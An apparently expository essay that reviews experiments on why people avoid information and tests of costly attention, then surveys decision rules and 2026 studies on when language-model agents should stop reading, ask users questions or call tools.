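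Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, offered people tests for two types of herpes. According to Golman and colleagues, 5% gave up 10 dollars to avoid the result for type 1, and 16% did so for type 2, which most subjects considered more serious. Everyone who avoided the first result also avoided the second. Some may have disliked the procedure or the effort of thinking about the result, but these were presumably similar for both types, so they are unlikely to explain why about three times as many people avoided the more frightening result.

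### Raising the stakes

If people refuse information because reading it takes too much effort, raising the stakes should eventually change their minds, because the information becomes more valuable while the effort stays the same. In the herpes experiment, more people refused when the stakes were higher. A more serious disease makes a diagnosis more useful but also more frightening, and for some people the fear mattered more.

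A rise in demand for information isn't conclusive either. In another experiment in *Fantasy and Dread*, people could pay to learn the result of a lottery early, although knowing it couldn't help them decide anything. The larger the prize, the more likely they were to pay. An observer who assumed that people want information only for making decisions would wrongly conclude that they paid more often because a better decision was worth more.

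A cleaner test makes the bad outcome worse without changing how much the agent can improve it by learning. Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025), in *Heads in the Sand*, came close to this in a laboratory experiment. At the end of the session, each group would hear either nothing or a series of distressing screams. Participants could find out at the start which it would be, or wait. Each person who found out early lowered the volume of any screams for the whole group.

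Sonderegger and colleagues told some groups that 20% of an earlier group had chosen to wait, and told others that 80% had. People told the higher figure expected more of their own group to wait, and therefore louder screams if the news was bad. In the model behind the experiment, one person can lower the volume by the same amount whatever the others do, so someone who weighed only this benefit against the effort of learning would have no reason to respond to the figure. But 33% of people told the higher figure chose to wait, compared with 24% of those told the lower one.

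The figure might also have influenced participants by suggesting what was normal. But those who heard the higher figure expected to feel worse after bad news and no different after good news, and a wish to conform wouldn't obviously explain that difference.

The average also hides opposite responses. When participants said what they would do for each possible number of people waiting, about 42% always chose to find out, and just under 9% always chose to wait. About 20% were more inclined to wait when others did, and another 20% were less inclined to. A greater loss from ignorance can therefore make one person more likely to find out and another less likely.

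When Exley and Kessler multiplied all the payments in their game by ten, 51% of subjects choosing for two strangers still didn't look, compared with 56% in a study from the same month with the smaller payments. Many of them probably weren't weighing anything. If they had been weighing the strangers' gains against the effort of a click, one would expect a larger drop, unless they cared very little about strangers.

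### Keeping the learning secret

An agent who fears other people's reactions should accept information if nobody else knows or suspects that she has it. This follows from Neyman's result that a player can't lose when she is the only one whose information improves. Secrecy should make no difference to someone who is short of time or dreads the news.

Golman and colleagues point out that refusing even a free medical test doesn't reveal active avoidance unless the observer can rule out effects on insurance rates. Making the test anonymous helps only if the person believes it is anonymous, since someone who refuses may either dread the result or doubt the anonymity. The offer has to be secret too, because an insurer who knows about it might draw conclusions from the refusal.

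*Diminishing personal information privacy weakens image concerns* reports an experiment that varied the audience for written feedback. "Dictators", whose decisions affected another participant, could bid money to block that person's feedback. In one treatment, only the dictator would receive it. In another, the experimenters would show it to everyone in the room and read it aloud, without identifying the dictator. Dictators in the public treatment might bid because they didn't want to hear the feedback or because they didn't want others to hear it, but the second reason can't explain a bid in the private treatment.

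Even when an agent acts in complete secrecy, she still observes herself. Most of Exley and Kessler's subjects were anonymous online workers who never met the people they affected, so any image they were protecting was mainly their image of themselves. Private access to the payoffs would not have helped them protect it.

### Letting people commit

If an agent's act is fixed in advance, an observer can ask whether she would still pay to avoid a message that takes no effort to read. She should no longer object if she had expected to misuse the information, as with the indulgence, but she should still object if she dreads the news. Asking only whether she now accepts the information isn't enough, because someone who refused it to save effort has even less reason to read it once it can't improve her act.

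A second kind of commitment removes the offer of information. An agent who can decline the offer at no cost has no reason to pay to have it removed, however little attention she has to spare. Roy-Chowdhury (2023), in *Temptation to Consume Information*, found that many people want it removed anyway. In the study, 662 adults in the United States could each claim a 4-dollar bonus, and 91% did. For 15% of participants, taking the bonus reduced a donation to charity by 15 dollars. A day or two later, participants could open a virtual envelope to find out whether they were in this group. They could no longer change their decision, so the information had no practical use.

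In the first session, participants ranked three arrangements for the second session: no envelope, a choice of whether to open it, or automatic opening. Roy-Chowdhury found that 49% ranked having no envelope first and did a short extra task to confirm this. Most of this group also preferred a choice to automatic opening. Of those who did, 43% were willing to pay some amount, at most 50 cents, to avoid being offered the envelope. This last group made up 16% of the whole sample.

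Opening the envelope cost between 25 cents and 1 dollar, so people could have disliked automatic opening just because they wanted to save money. But declining was free, and participants knew that the second session would take about the same time whatever happened. Saving money or time therefore can't explain why they paid to remove the choice. They may still have wanted to avoid the effort of deciding. Roy-Chowdhury's explanation is that people want not to know but expect to be tempted to open the envelope.

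Half of the participants faced the offer to open the envelope for a payment, whatever they had asked for. Of the 184 in this group who had preferred not knowing to knowing, 5.4% paid to open it. Removing the offer would therefore have changed very few decisions, and the main benefit would have been to spare people the effort of resisting. As evidence of that effort, Roy-Chowdhury reports that people who had been willing to pay more to avoid the offer took longer to turn it down. However, one would also expect slow decisions from people who were simply unsure, so timing alone can't distinguish temptation from indecision.

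### What costly attention rules out

An observer who may assume any cost of attention can explain any single refusal as rational inattention, but not every pattern of choices. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, identify exactly which patterns of mistakes are consistent with some cost. The test needs to know how often a person chooses each act in each state, what each act pays, and how likely the states were beforehand. The choices must then meet two conditions:

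| Condition | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No improving action switches | Over the occasions when she picks an act, no other act would have paid more on average | She bets on red in cases where blue wins more often and pays the same |
| No improving attention cycles | Swapping her ways of paying attention between decisions would not raise her total payoff | She looks more carefully when less depends on it |

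Caplin and Dean's 2014 working paper gives an example of the second kind of violation. Two states are equally likely. In decision A, a correct choice pays 10 in state 1 and 20 in state 2. In decision B, it pays 10 in both states. In either state, someone chooses correctly two-thirds of the time in A and three-quarters of the time in B.

| | Payoff with the attention she used | Payoff with the attention swapped |
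|---|---|---|
| Decision A | 10.00 | 11.25 |
| Decision B | 7.50 | 6.67 |
| Total | 17.50 | 17.92 |

Swapping would still use the same two ways of paying attention, once each, so the total cost would stay the same, but her payoff would rise by 0.42. No cost function, whether based on mutual information or not, can explain why she didn't swap.

Caplin and Dean prove that the two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, so if the choices meet both, some cost of attention explains them. The observer can always find such a cost under which ignoring everything is free and more information never costs less.

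A violation doesn't show that information had negative value, because the person may have grown tired between decisions, misunderstood the prizes or cared about something the observer didn't record. The person facing an indulgence violates the first condition if the observer uses today's payoffs, because she indulges when abstaining would be better, but she meets it if the observer uses tomorrow's payoffs.

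Even choices that meet both conditions do not show that the person was saving effort. The theory subtracts a cost for each way of learning, and that cost can represent dread as well as effort. The woman at risk of Huntington's disease expected a test to improve her plans by 3 and lower her wellbeing by 5. An observer who knew only about the plans could explain her refusal by any processing cost above 3. As long as her dread is the same whatever she has to decide, her choices will meet both conditions.

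### Counting red and blue balls

To apply the test, Caplin and Dean showed students at New York University screens with 100 red and blue balls. In the first experiment, 46 students had to tell whether 49 or 51 of the balls were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time. As the prize for a correct answer rose from 2 to 30 dollars, accuracy rose from 62% to 77%. Only one student significantly violated the first condition, and 83% showed no significant violation of the second.

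Students also gave more attention to the distinctions that earned larger prizes. In another experiment, 24 students saw screens with 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls, and the prize for telling 29 from 31 could differ from the prize for telling 69 from 71. When the prize for telling 29 from 31 rose from 1 dollar to 10, accuracy on those screens rose from 67% to 77%. In this experiment, 79% of students showed no significant violation of the second condition.

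Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, confirm that people adjust their attention to incentives, but find that the costs of attention don't follow mutual information. In an experiment reported in a 2018 version of the article, they paid 52 subjects in points, each of which raised the chance of winning $40. Paying in points avoids having to guess how much an extra dollar is worth to someone. Accuracy rose from 67% when a correct answer earned 5 points to 75% when it earned 95. Again, most subjects (81%) showed no significant violation of either condition.

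This test is easy to pass. With two equally likely states and equal prizes, the second condition requires only that accuracy doesn't fall as the prize rises. Each subject also answered only 50 questions at each prize level, so a moderate violation could go unnoticed. The mutual-information model makes a much more specific prediction. If q is the chance of a correct answer, R the prize and λ the price of a nat, then in this task

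ln [q / (1 − q)] = R/λ.

The subjects answered correctly 67% of the time when the reward was 5 points, which determines λ. With that λ, the log odds of a correct answer should be 19 times as large when the reward is 95 points. That would mean about one mistake in 700,000 answers, but the subjects made one in four.

Averaging across people exaggerates the gap, because some find counting much harder than others and no single λ describes them all. But Dean and Neligh still find a gap when they look at individuals. In 221 comparisons of the same person at two prize levels, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the model predicts in 66 and significantly faster in 8. The screens also varied a little in difficulty, although Dean and Neligh expect this to matter less with 100 randomly placed balls.

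Another experiment, with 23 subjects, tested the objection that mutual information ignores how similar states are. Subjects had to say whether the number of red balls was above or below a threshold near 50, and the prize was the same at every distance from the threshold. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from 50, whereas mutual information predicts that it would stay the same. Dean and Neligh's data fit best with costs that make similar states harder to distinguish and let accuracy respond more flexibly to rewards.

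These experiments are also evidence against theories of choice that assume people's attention never changes. Dean and Neligh offered 28 subjects a choice between a guaranteed 50 points and a bet that paid slightly more than that in state 1 and less in state 2. In state 1, subjects took the bet 28% of the time. Adding a third option, which paid nothing in state 1 and 100 points in state 2, raised that share to 56%. Matějka and McKay had predicted this kind of increase.

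### How much avoidance is really cost?

In the four-version study by Exley and Kessler, the share who didn't look fell from 65% to 45% when the experimenters removed image concerns, conflicts between people and bad news. These reasons, which could give information negative value, account for about three-tenths of the original avoidance. The new layout cut the share by another 25 percentage points, to 20%. By this rough count, about seven-tenths of the apparent avoidance came from effort, inattention, confusion or something else unrelated to a wish not to know. The exact split might change if the experimenters removed the reasons in a different order.

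The proportion is probably different when the news is frightening. The effort of reading for two minutes can explain why someone turns down facts about light bulbs, but not why more people give up 10 dollars to avoid one herpes result than another. Sonderegger and colleagues report that avoidance rates in earlier studies range from 5% to more than 90%, with the highest in Oster and others' study of testing for Huntington's disease, so no single percentage can describe avoidance in general. Effort or inattention is the better first guess when the information concerns small payments or household purchases, while dread is more likely when it is a serious diagnosis that someone could hear in one sentence.

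These designs are worse at separating a sensible decision to save effort from carelessness. The subjects who passed up 15 cents by not clicking may have judged that the click wasn't worth it, or may never have thought about it. Only the first would be rational ignorance. La Nauze and Myers come closest to telling the two apart because they measure effort separately, but they do so with a different task at the end of the session, when people may have been more tired.

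The experiments also don't fully separate effort from dread, because none of them includes both a short and a long version of the same unwelcome fact. If people refused a ten-page account of a diagnosis but accepted the same diagnosis in one line, the length would explain their refusal. If they refused both, the experimenter could offer a similar one-line message with nothing unpleasant in it. People who accepted that message but refused the diagnosis would be avoiding what they might learn.

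## How should an artificial agent decide when to stop reading and thinking?

An agent can improve a decision by reading another document or by thinking longer about what it has already read. A chess program that examines one more line of play may find that its intended move loses, even though it gets no new information about the board. In 1968, J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good, the author of the theorem on free information, both proposed that a program should choose its computations by how much they are likely to improve its decision. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to them.

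Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later built a theory of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about how much to reason, on this idea. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in a decision from one more step of thinking, minus the cost of that step. The agent keeps carrying out the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, then takes the act that currently looks best. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives a more far-sighted definition: the improvement from taking a step and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of all the steps. The two definitions can lead an agent to very different choices.

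If each step costs c and the agent stops after N steps, its expected payoff is

E[maxₐ μ(a) − cN],

where μ(a) is its estimate of act a's payoff when it stops. Hay and colleagues prove that the best plan takes, on average, no more steps than the value of perfect information divided by c. In the worked example a perfect report is worth 40, so at a cost of 1 per step the agent should average at most 40 steps.

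### Paying for an algorithm

Standard decision theory has trouble explaining why anyone would pay for a calculation. A given number is either prime or not, so an ideal reasoner would never be unsure which. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, allow for an agent that is unsure. Their agent chooses an algorithm M and has beliefs about what M will output and how long it will take, even where mathematics already fixes both. Its expected payoff is

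Σₛ P(s) u(s, M(s), C(M, s)),

where M(s) is the act that M selects in state s and C(M, s) is the algorithm's complexity, such as its running time.

Suppose the agent wins 1,000 dollars for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses 1,000 for a wrong answer and gets 1 dollar for passing. If the number is as likely to be prime as not, a guess earns nothing on average, so the agent should pass unless working out the answer costs less than 999 dollars. For any number, some trivial program immediately prints the right answer, but the agent doesn't know whether it is the one that prints "prime" or the one that prints "not prime".

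Halpern and Pass's most useful example is a safe containing a secret number between 1 and 1,000. The number is worth a million dollars to the agent. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits, so there are about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and the agent has time to try about a million. Its chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so the attempt is worth about a dollar. If someone tells the agent the first 20 digits, only about a million combinations remain, so it can try them all and is sure of the million dollars.

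The 20 digits are valuable only because they save computation. They don't change the probabilities of the secret, since each of the 1,000 numbers is still equally likely. A calculation based only on those probabilities would therefore give the digits a value of zero. That would be correct if computing required no resources, because the agent could then try every combination without help. An agent choosing what to read therefore shouldn't reject a text just because it contains no information about the answer. An index, for example, can make a large archive usable without answering the reader's question.

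Costly computation can also make relevant information worthless. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent wins 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100. Answers to seven yes-or-no questions would identify the number and raise the agent's expected payoff from 1 to 100, a gain of 99. Suppose instead that an informant sends the product of two large primes and promises to reveal the number once the agent has factored it. This offer would also be worth 99 if computation were free. But if the cost of factoring is deducted from the payoff, the agent may do better to ignore the offer.

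### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

In the worked example, the risky act pays 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 100, while the safe act pays 0. The agent can buy independent reports that are each right 60% of the time. One favourable report raises the probability of success to exactly 50%, which gives the risky act an expected payoff of 0, the same as the safe act. A single report is therefore worth 0. Two reports are both favourable in 24% of cases, which raises the probability of success to 60% and the risky act's expected payoff to 20. The pair is therefore worth 0.24 × 20 = 4.8.

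If each report costs 1, an agent that looks only one step ahead values the first at 0 − 1 = −1 and buys nothing. An agent that looks two steps ahead buys one report, and a second only if the first is favourable, which happens 48% of the time. It pays 1.48 on average for a gain of 4.8. Looking further ahead is better still:

| Plan | Reports read, on average | Gross value | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
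| Look one step ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read one, and another if it is favourable | 1.5 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Read ten, then decide | 10 | 15.3 | 5.3 |
| Best plan | 12.4 | 23.5 | 11.1 |

Under the best plan, the agent reads until favourable verdicts lead by five or unfavourable ones lead by three. No fixed number of reports is sure to be enough, because the verdicts could keep alternating. Hay and colleagues use a similar example to show that an agent should sometimes spend more on deciding than the decision is worth. After 41 reports, the agent has spent more than a perfect report would have been worth to it. If neither side has a large enough lead, it should still read on, because it can't recover what it has spent.

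Hay and colleagues also prove that, if an agent's estimates are correct, the one-step rule may make it stop thinking too early but never too late. Whenever the rule recommends another computation, the best plan does too. The rule is also right to stop if it would stop in every situation the agent could reach later. Hay and colleagues use this result to limit how many simulated trials an agent should run when choosing between a certain payoff and an option whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If success pays 1 and each trial costs 0.01, the agent should never run more than 22 trials.

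Even with the best stopping rule, two careful readers can reach opposite conclusions from the same series of reports, as Halpern and Pass point out. Suppose a second agent faces the same gamble but has already seen one unfavourable report. Both agents are then offered two unfavourable reports followed by seven favourable ones. The second agent stops after the first two and plays safe, because it has now seen three more unfavourable reports than favourable ones. The first agent reads all nine and takes the risk. Given what reading costs, neither has made a mistake.

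### How much is a little information worth?

In 1984, Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave conditions under which the first small amount of information is worth nothing at the margin. Free information never hurts a lone decision-maker, so under these conditions its value must rise at an increasing rate over some range, unless it is useless in any amount. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) notes that the original result assumes a finite number of states and signals, and extends it to a more general setting. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition that depends only on the source of information, not on what the decision-maker wants.

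Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains the usual reason. When there are finitely many acts, each is best over a range of beliefs, and information that leaves beliefs within the same range can't change the agent's choice. In the worked example, a report too weak to raise the probability of success above 50% is therefore worthless.

Whitmeyer argues that this conclusion depends on how one measures the amount of information. The 60% report carries 0.019 nats. A report that is perfect one time in 35 and blank otherwise carries the same amount but is worth 40/35, or 1.14. Whitmeyer measures information by how far it moves beliefs on average, as posterior-separable costs do, and assumes that the agent gets the most useful report of each size. The first small amount then always has positive value, and returns never increase. The inattentive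 agent who designed its own report fits this pattern, since it would pay up to 247 per nat for the first small amount. If the agent instead gets the least useful report of each size, small amounts are almost always worthless.

An artificial agent can seldom design the reports it gets from a search engine or a test, so its position is often closer to the one Radner and Stiglitz described. If it judges each page separately, it may stop before reading anything. It can do better by comparing whole reading plans, or by looking for a source that rarely has an answer but answers the question decisively when it does.

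### Deciding how long to decide

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. An agent that first asked whether the estimate was worth making would need another estimate, and so on without end. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their model does not resolve this problem. Their agent assigns probabilities to events such as a program halting within 10,000 steps, and working out those probabilities takes computation too.

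Making such estimates can reduce the agent's payoff by more than a better plan adds. Suppose the agent in the worked example loses 0.5 each time it works out whether to continue. Under the best plan it does so 13.4 times on average, which reduces its net payoff from 11.1 to 4.4. It would do better to read ten reports without checking, which would give it 5.3.

The most common remedy is to work out the rule in advance. Once someone has calculated that the agent should stop at a lead of five or three, the agent only has to count, and the same calculation serves every later decision of that kind. If the calculation is too hard, an agent can learn a rule from practice. In the published version of *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) trained a method that came close to the best possible performance on three problems: when to stop, how to divide computation between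 options, and how to plan. The method was still useful in an emergency-management scenario after they counted the time it spent on metareasoning.

Another remedy is a rule that takes so little computation that the agent needn't consider whether to apply it. The one-step rule often takes little enough, and so does a fixed time limit. An upper limit on the value of information also helps. An agent that knows a perfect report would be worth 40 can reject a search that costs 50 without estimating what the search would find.

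None of these remedies solves the regress in principle. A stored rule may not fit a new situation, and noticing the mismatch takes thought. Halpern and Pass suggest that the algorithms could compute the probabilities as well as the act, so that choosing an algorithm would also settle how much the agent thinks about thinking. But then something outside the algorithm has to choose it. For an artificial agent, a designer or a training process usually makes that choice, and a lot of work can go into it because the agent will use the result many times.

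### Language models that know the odds

A language-model agent faces these choices whenever it can search the web, run a test or call another program. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives the agent an estimate of how likely it is to succeed without more information, and the agent then reasons about whether to get more. Ding and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with rewards that shrink each time the agent looks for information.

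Their simplest task is a game with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The model can pick a box, or first open one to check, which multiplies its eventual reward by a known factor between 0 and 1. The best policy is to pick a box once its probability of holding the prize exceeds that factor. The model followed this policy in 94% of 100 games when the prompt gave the probabilities, and in 23% when the prompt left them out. The 23% doesn't show poor reasoning, because nobody could find the best policy without the probabilities. A fairer comparison is with the same model given the probabilities but not allowed to reason before answering, which followed the best policy only 20% of the time.

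In most real tasks, nobody knows the probabilities. Ding and colleagues next gave the model 1,000 factual questions and let it search before answering each one. Searching is worthwhile if the chance of being right afterwards, multiplied by the discount, is at least the chance of being right now. With a discount of 0.5 and a 58% chance of being right after a search, the model should answer directly only if it is more than 29% sure. The model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 62 percentage points on average. Rescaling its stated confidence against known results cut the gap to 3 points.

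| Policy | Questions looked up | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always look up | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| The model decides | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| The model decides, knowing its rescaled confidence | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Always looking up the answer gives more right answers than the last two policies but earns less reward. Most of the gain comes from letting the model choose whether to look it up, and giving it the rescaled confidence adds only 0.010.

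In a third task, the model had to read data files whose format it could either guess from the file name or check with a test that reduced its reward. Training on the discounted reward alone produced a model that always ran a test before trying its code, regardless of how the penalties for testing and trying code compared. Training with estimates of the likely format produced a model that adapted to those penalties, and raised the average reward from 0.259 to 0.268. The estimates came from a separate small predictor that Ding and colleagues trained on 1,400 examples, so the method depends on having such data.

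### When to question a user

An agent booking a flight can ask the user about budget, departure times and layovers, but every question takes up the user's time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the gross value of information to this choice. Let V(b) be the expected payoff of the best act under belief b, and b_y the agent's belief after reply y. The agent asks the question with the highest value of

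Σ_y P(y) V(b_y) − V(b) − c,

where c is the cost of a question, and it acts once no question scores above zero. The language model supplies every estimate. It assigns probabilities to what the user might want, predicts the replies, and revises the probabilities after each imagined reply.

Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and shopping online. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal, so an agent following the rule kept asking for longer about diseases. Agents that stop at a fixed level of confidence can't adjust to the stakes in this way. The rule matched or beat the best rival method in 18 of 20 conditions, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned the rivals to each task. It did less well when questions were expensive. These are Gemini's results on the animals and diseases together:

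| Cost of a question | Best tuned rival | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

When each question deducted 0.20 from the score, the best rival asked nothing and scored 0, so the agent following the rule lost by asking too many questions. This is surprising because the rule looks only one step ahead and should stop too early. But Hay and colleagues' result assumes correct estimates, and Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. Choosing the question with the highest estimated value also favours questions whose value the model has overestimated. Such an error hardly matters when the deduction is 0.01, but at 0.20 it can turn a small gain into a loss.

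Dong and colleagues also assign the same cost to every question, although a fifth question may annoy a user more than the first, and a question about symptoms may be more intrusive than one about seat preferences. They supply the list of possible questions, so their experiments don't test whether the agent can think of a good one.

### Need, utility and affordability

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the decision to use a tool into three parts. *Need* is whether the model would do badly without the tool. *Utility* is the model's score with the tool minus its score without it, which corresponds to gross value. *Affordability* is whether the gain justifies the cost or, when calls are limited, whether to use one on this task.

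They tested seven models on six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. The table gives the scores for describing 500 people, places and things that came up in real chat logs. The last column shows what each model would have scored, and how often it would have searched, if it had searched only when searching raised its score.

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself (share searched) | Best choice in hindsight (share searched) |
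|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

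Wu and colleagues report that four of the seven models made redundant calls and did worse. These must be the two Qwen models, Llama and Gemma, which searched more often than the hindsight policy and scored lower. They did worse only compared with that policy, since all four scored at least 0.10 higher than they did without searching. The other three models searched too rarely, and one of them, Mistral, never searched.

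The hindsight column also overstates how much a better decision could achieve. Scores vary by chance, so picking the better of two scores for each question would raise the average even if searching made no difference. This matters most for GPT-5.5, whose answers vary from run to run and whose average is almost the same with and without searching.

Some tool calls make an agent's answers worse. On questions where GPT-OSS-120B would have done badly or only moderately well without searching, a search improved its factual accuracy 44% of the time. On questions where it would already have done well, a search lowered its accuracy 32% of the time. Part of this contrast is inevitable, because a score near the top has little room to rise. Llama's results with the calculator are stronger evidence of harm. On a set of difficult word problems, it used the calculator 97% of the time and got 2% right.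 When Wu and colleagues let it use the calculator on only 20% of the problems, it got 14% right. The calculator was free and gave correct results, but Llama couldn't use it properly.

To improve these decisions, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict need from the model's internal activity. With enough tool calls for 40% of the questions about people, places and things, Gemma scored 0.67 when it chose which questions to use them on and 0.71 when the classifier chose. Predicting utility was much harder, because that also requires forecasting what the tool will return and how well the model will use it. The difference between need and utility mattered on the difficult word problems, where Mistral needed help but the calculator didn't provide it. Mistral's score fell from 0.51 to 0.43 when the need classifier made it use the calculator far more often.

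### Learned stopping rules

Some tools are useful only in combination. An agent handling an exchange, for example, may need to look up both the customer's order and the shop's stock. As with the two 60% reports, an agent that judges tools one at a time may stop with none. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with CAM-DF, a learned rule for how many tools to give an agent before it starts work. The rule goes through a list of tools in order of likely relevance and, after each one, compares the payoff of stopping there with that of the best longer list. Training gives more weight to mistakes that reduce the payoff more.

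On 67 retail tasks, completing a task added 1 to the score and each tool subtracted 0.12. CAM-DF scored 0.400 on average, compared with 0.277 for giving every task the same number of tools and 0.352 for stopping once the current tools seemed sufficient. The best possible stopping points would have scored 0.513. In live trials on the retail tasks, agents with CAM-DF had 37% fewer tools (4.4 on average instead of seven) and completed 67% of tasks, compared with 58% for agents with every tool. The reduction in tools is the clearer result, because the difference in completion rates could be due to chance.

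Feng and colleagues tested the approach on 1,343 tasks in five areas, and it didn't win in all of them. It broke even on 114 telecom tasks, and a simpler rule earned slightly more on 28 airline tasks. CAM-DF also settles the list before running any tool. In the worked example, that is like deciding in advance to read ten reports, which gives up the gain from stopping when the early verdicts agree.

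A rule that decides before each tool call can use what the agent has already learned. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule for models that answer questions about images with tools such as text recognition and object detection. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-30B for its best answer before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. Of these calls, 11.8% corrected a wrong answer, 9.9% made a right answer wrong, and the other 78.3% didn't change whether the answer was right.

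ToolGate has to act before the call because the model can't reliably ignore a bad result afterwards. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues showed the model images containing a certain object, along with a false tool report that the object was absent. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.99 to seeing the object when the report was true and 0.14 when it was false. Telling the model to distrust reports that contradicted the image raised the 0.14 only to 0.46. Free disposal therefore fails once the report is in the model's context, but the agent can still decline the call beforehand.

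With ToolGate, the model made 1.02 tool calls per question instead of 2.73. Across two models, token use fell to 64–69% of its former level, with little change in accuracy. Accuracy rose by 1.65 points when Liu and colleagues trained ToolGate on the kinds of images it would face. But in training, a call counts as worth making only if it immediately corrects a wrong answer and the final answer is also right. If two calls are useful only together, the first would fail this test, so the training has the flaw of looking only one step ahead.

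The robot-memory method that Strauss and colleagues proposed in October 2026 avoids this fault in principle. It estimates the value of a whole set of memories at once, so two camera frames that are useless separately can be worth recalling together. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of memories, so Strauss and colleagues suggest making small changes to the previous set at each step. Their pilot system moves a pointer through memory in this way. In a simple maze, it reached an average return of 0.95 after 590,000 training steps, compared with 940,000 for a system that chose absolute positions in memory. The result supports the search method but doesn't test the value estimates, which the pilot didn't use.

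### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it estimates | What it treats as cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate-Then-Act | The chance of success with what the agent knows now | A percentage of the reward for each step | It needs data from which to estimate that chance |
| Rule for questioning users | The gain from the next answer | The same charge for every question | Agents ask too much when questions are expensive |
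| Need classifier | Whether the model would do badly without the tool | A limit on the number of calls | Needing help doesn't mean the tool will help |
| CAM-DF | Stopping now against the best longer list of tools | A price for each tool | The list can't change after the first result |
| ToolGate | Whether a call will correct the answer at once | No explicit price; fewer calls save tokens | It skips calls that pay off later |
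| Memory retrieval | The joint value of a set of memories | A charge for each memory | The estimator of value doesn't exist yet |

The results aren't directly comparable because each team chose its own tasks and prices, and none of the teams tested the strongest models of late 2026. But the methods that worked best in practice estimate a model's chance of success without help, which depends only on the model and the task and can therefore be estimated from past results. The value of a search also depends on what the search will find. An agent can therefore use these estimates to rank tasks by need when calls are scarce, but not to decide whether a particular call is worth its price.

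ToolGate has no explicit price for a call, so its decision to skip one doesn't show whether the call would have spoiled a right answer or changed nothing. Training treats both kinds of call the same way. If tokens became free, the agent would lose nothing by making the calls that change nothing, but it should still refuse those that would spoil its answers.

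## How can an attention budget keep the two reasons apart?

An *attention budget* is the limit an agent sets on how much it will read, search, ask or compute before acting. A simple way to keep within it is to rank items by net value and skip any that score below zero. Under current conditions, this correctly excludes both items that take more effort than they're worth and items that are harmful. But when the budget, the effort required or the stakes change, the agent can't tell from the score alone which items to reconsider.

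### Two refusals with the same score

The 80% report on the risky act has a gross value of 20 points and takes 25 points of effort to read. We can compare it with learning whether the later harm from the indulgence will be mild or severe. Learning this was worth −0.10 units of pleasure to today's self, because tomorrow's self would indulge whenever the harm was mild. If a unit of pleasure is worth 40 points, the gross value is −4 points. We assume that looking up the fact takes 1 point of effort.

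| | Report on the risky act | Fact about the indulgence |
|---|---|---|
| Gross value | 20 | −4 |
| Price | 25 | 1 |
| Net value | −5 | −5 |
| Net value if reading becomes free | 20 | −4 |
| Net value if the stakes double | 15 | −9 |

An agent that stores only the −5 can make two mistakes. The first is to treat the report as dangerous. If the report's price then falls to 10, the agent still refuses it and gives up 10 points on every such decision. If the stakes double instead, it gives up 15. It won't discover the mistake by itself, because it never reads the report.

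Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues suggest in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* that evolution can produce this mistake. Approaching a snake to find out whether it was venomous once risked a bite, so avoiding all snakes made sense. Many people still recoil from a snake behind glass, where looking is safe. Some of them may just dislike the sight, in which case making it easier to look wouldn't change their minds.

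Training can have a similar effect on an artificial agent. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that heavy penalties for using tools early in training may lead a model to avoid them instead of learning when they help. But a model that stops using a tool hasn't necessarily made a mistake. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a visual agent trained on 1,200 spatial questions used tools about 20% of the time early on and then almost stopped using them. Its accuracy rose, so it had apparently learned to manage without them. If someone later improved the tools, though, the agent would have no recent experience to learn that from.

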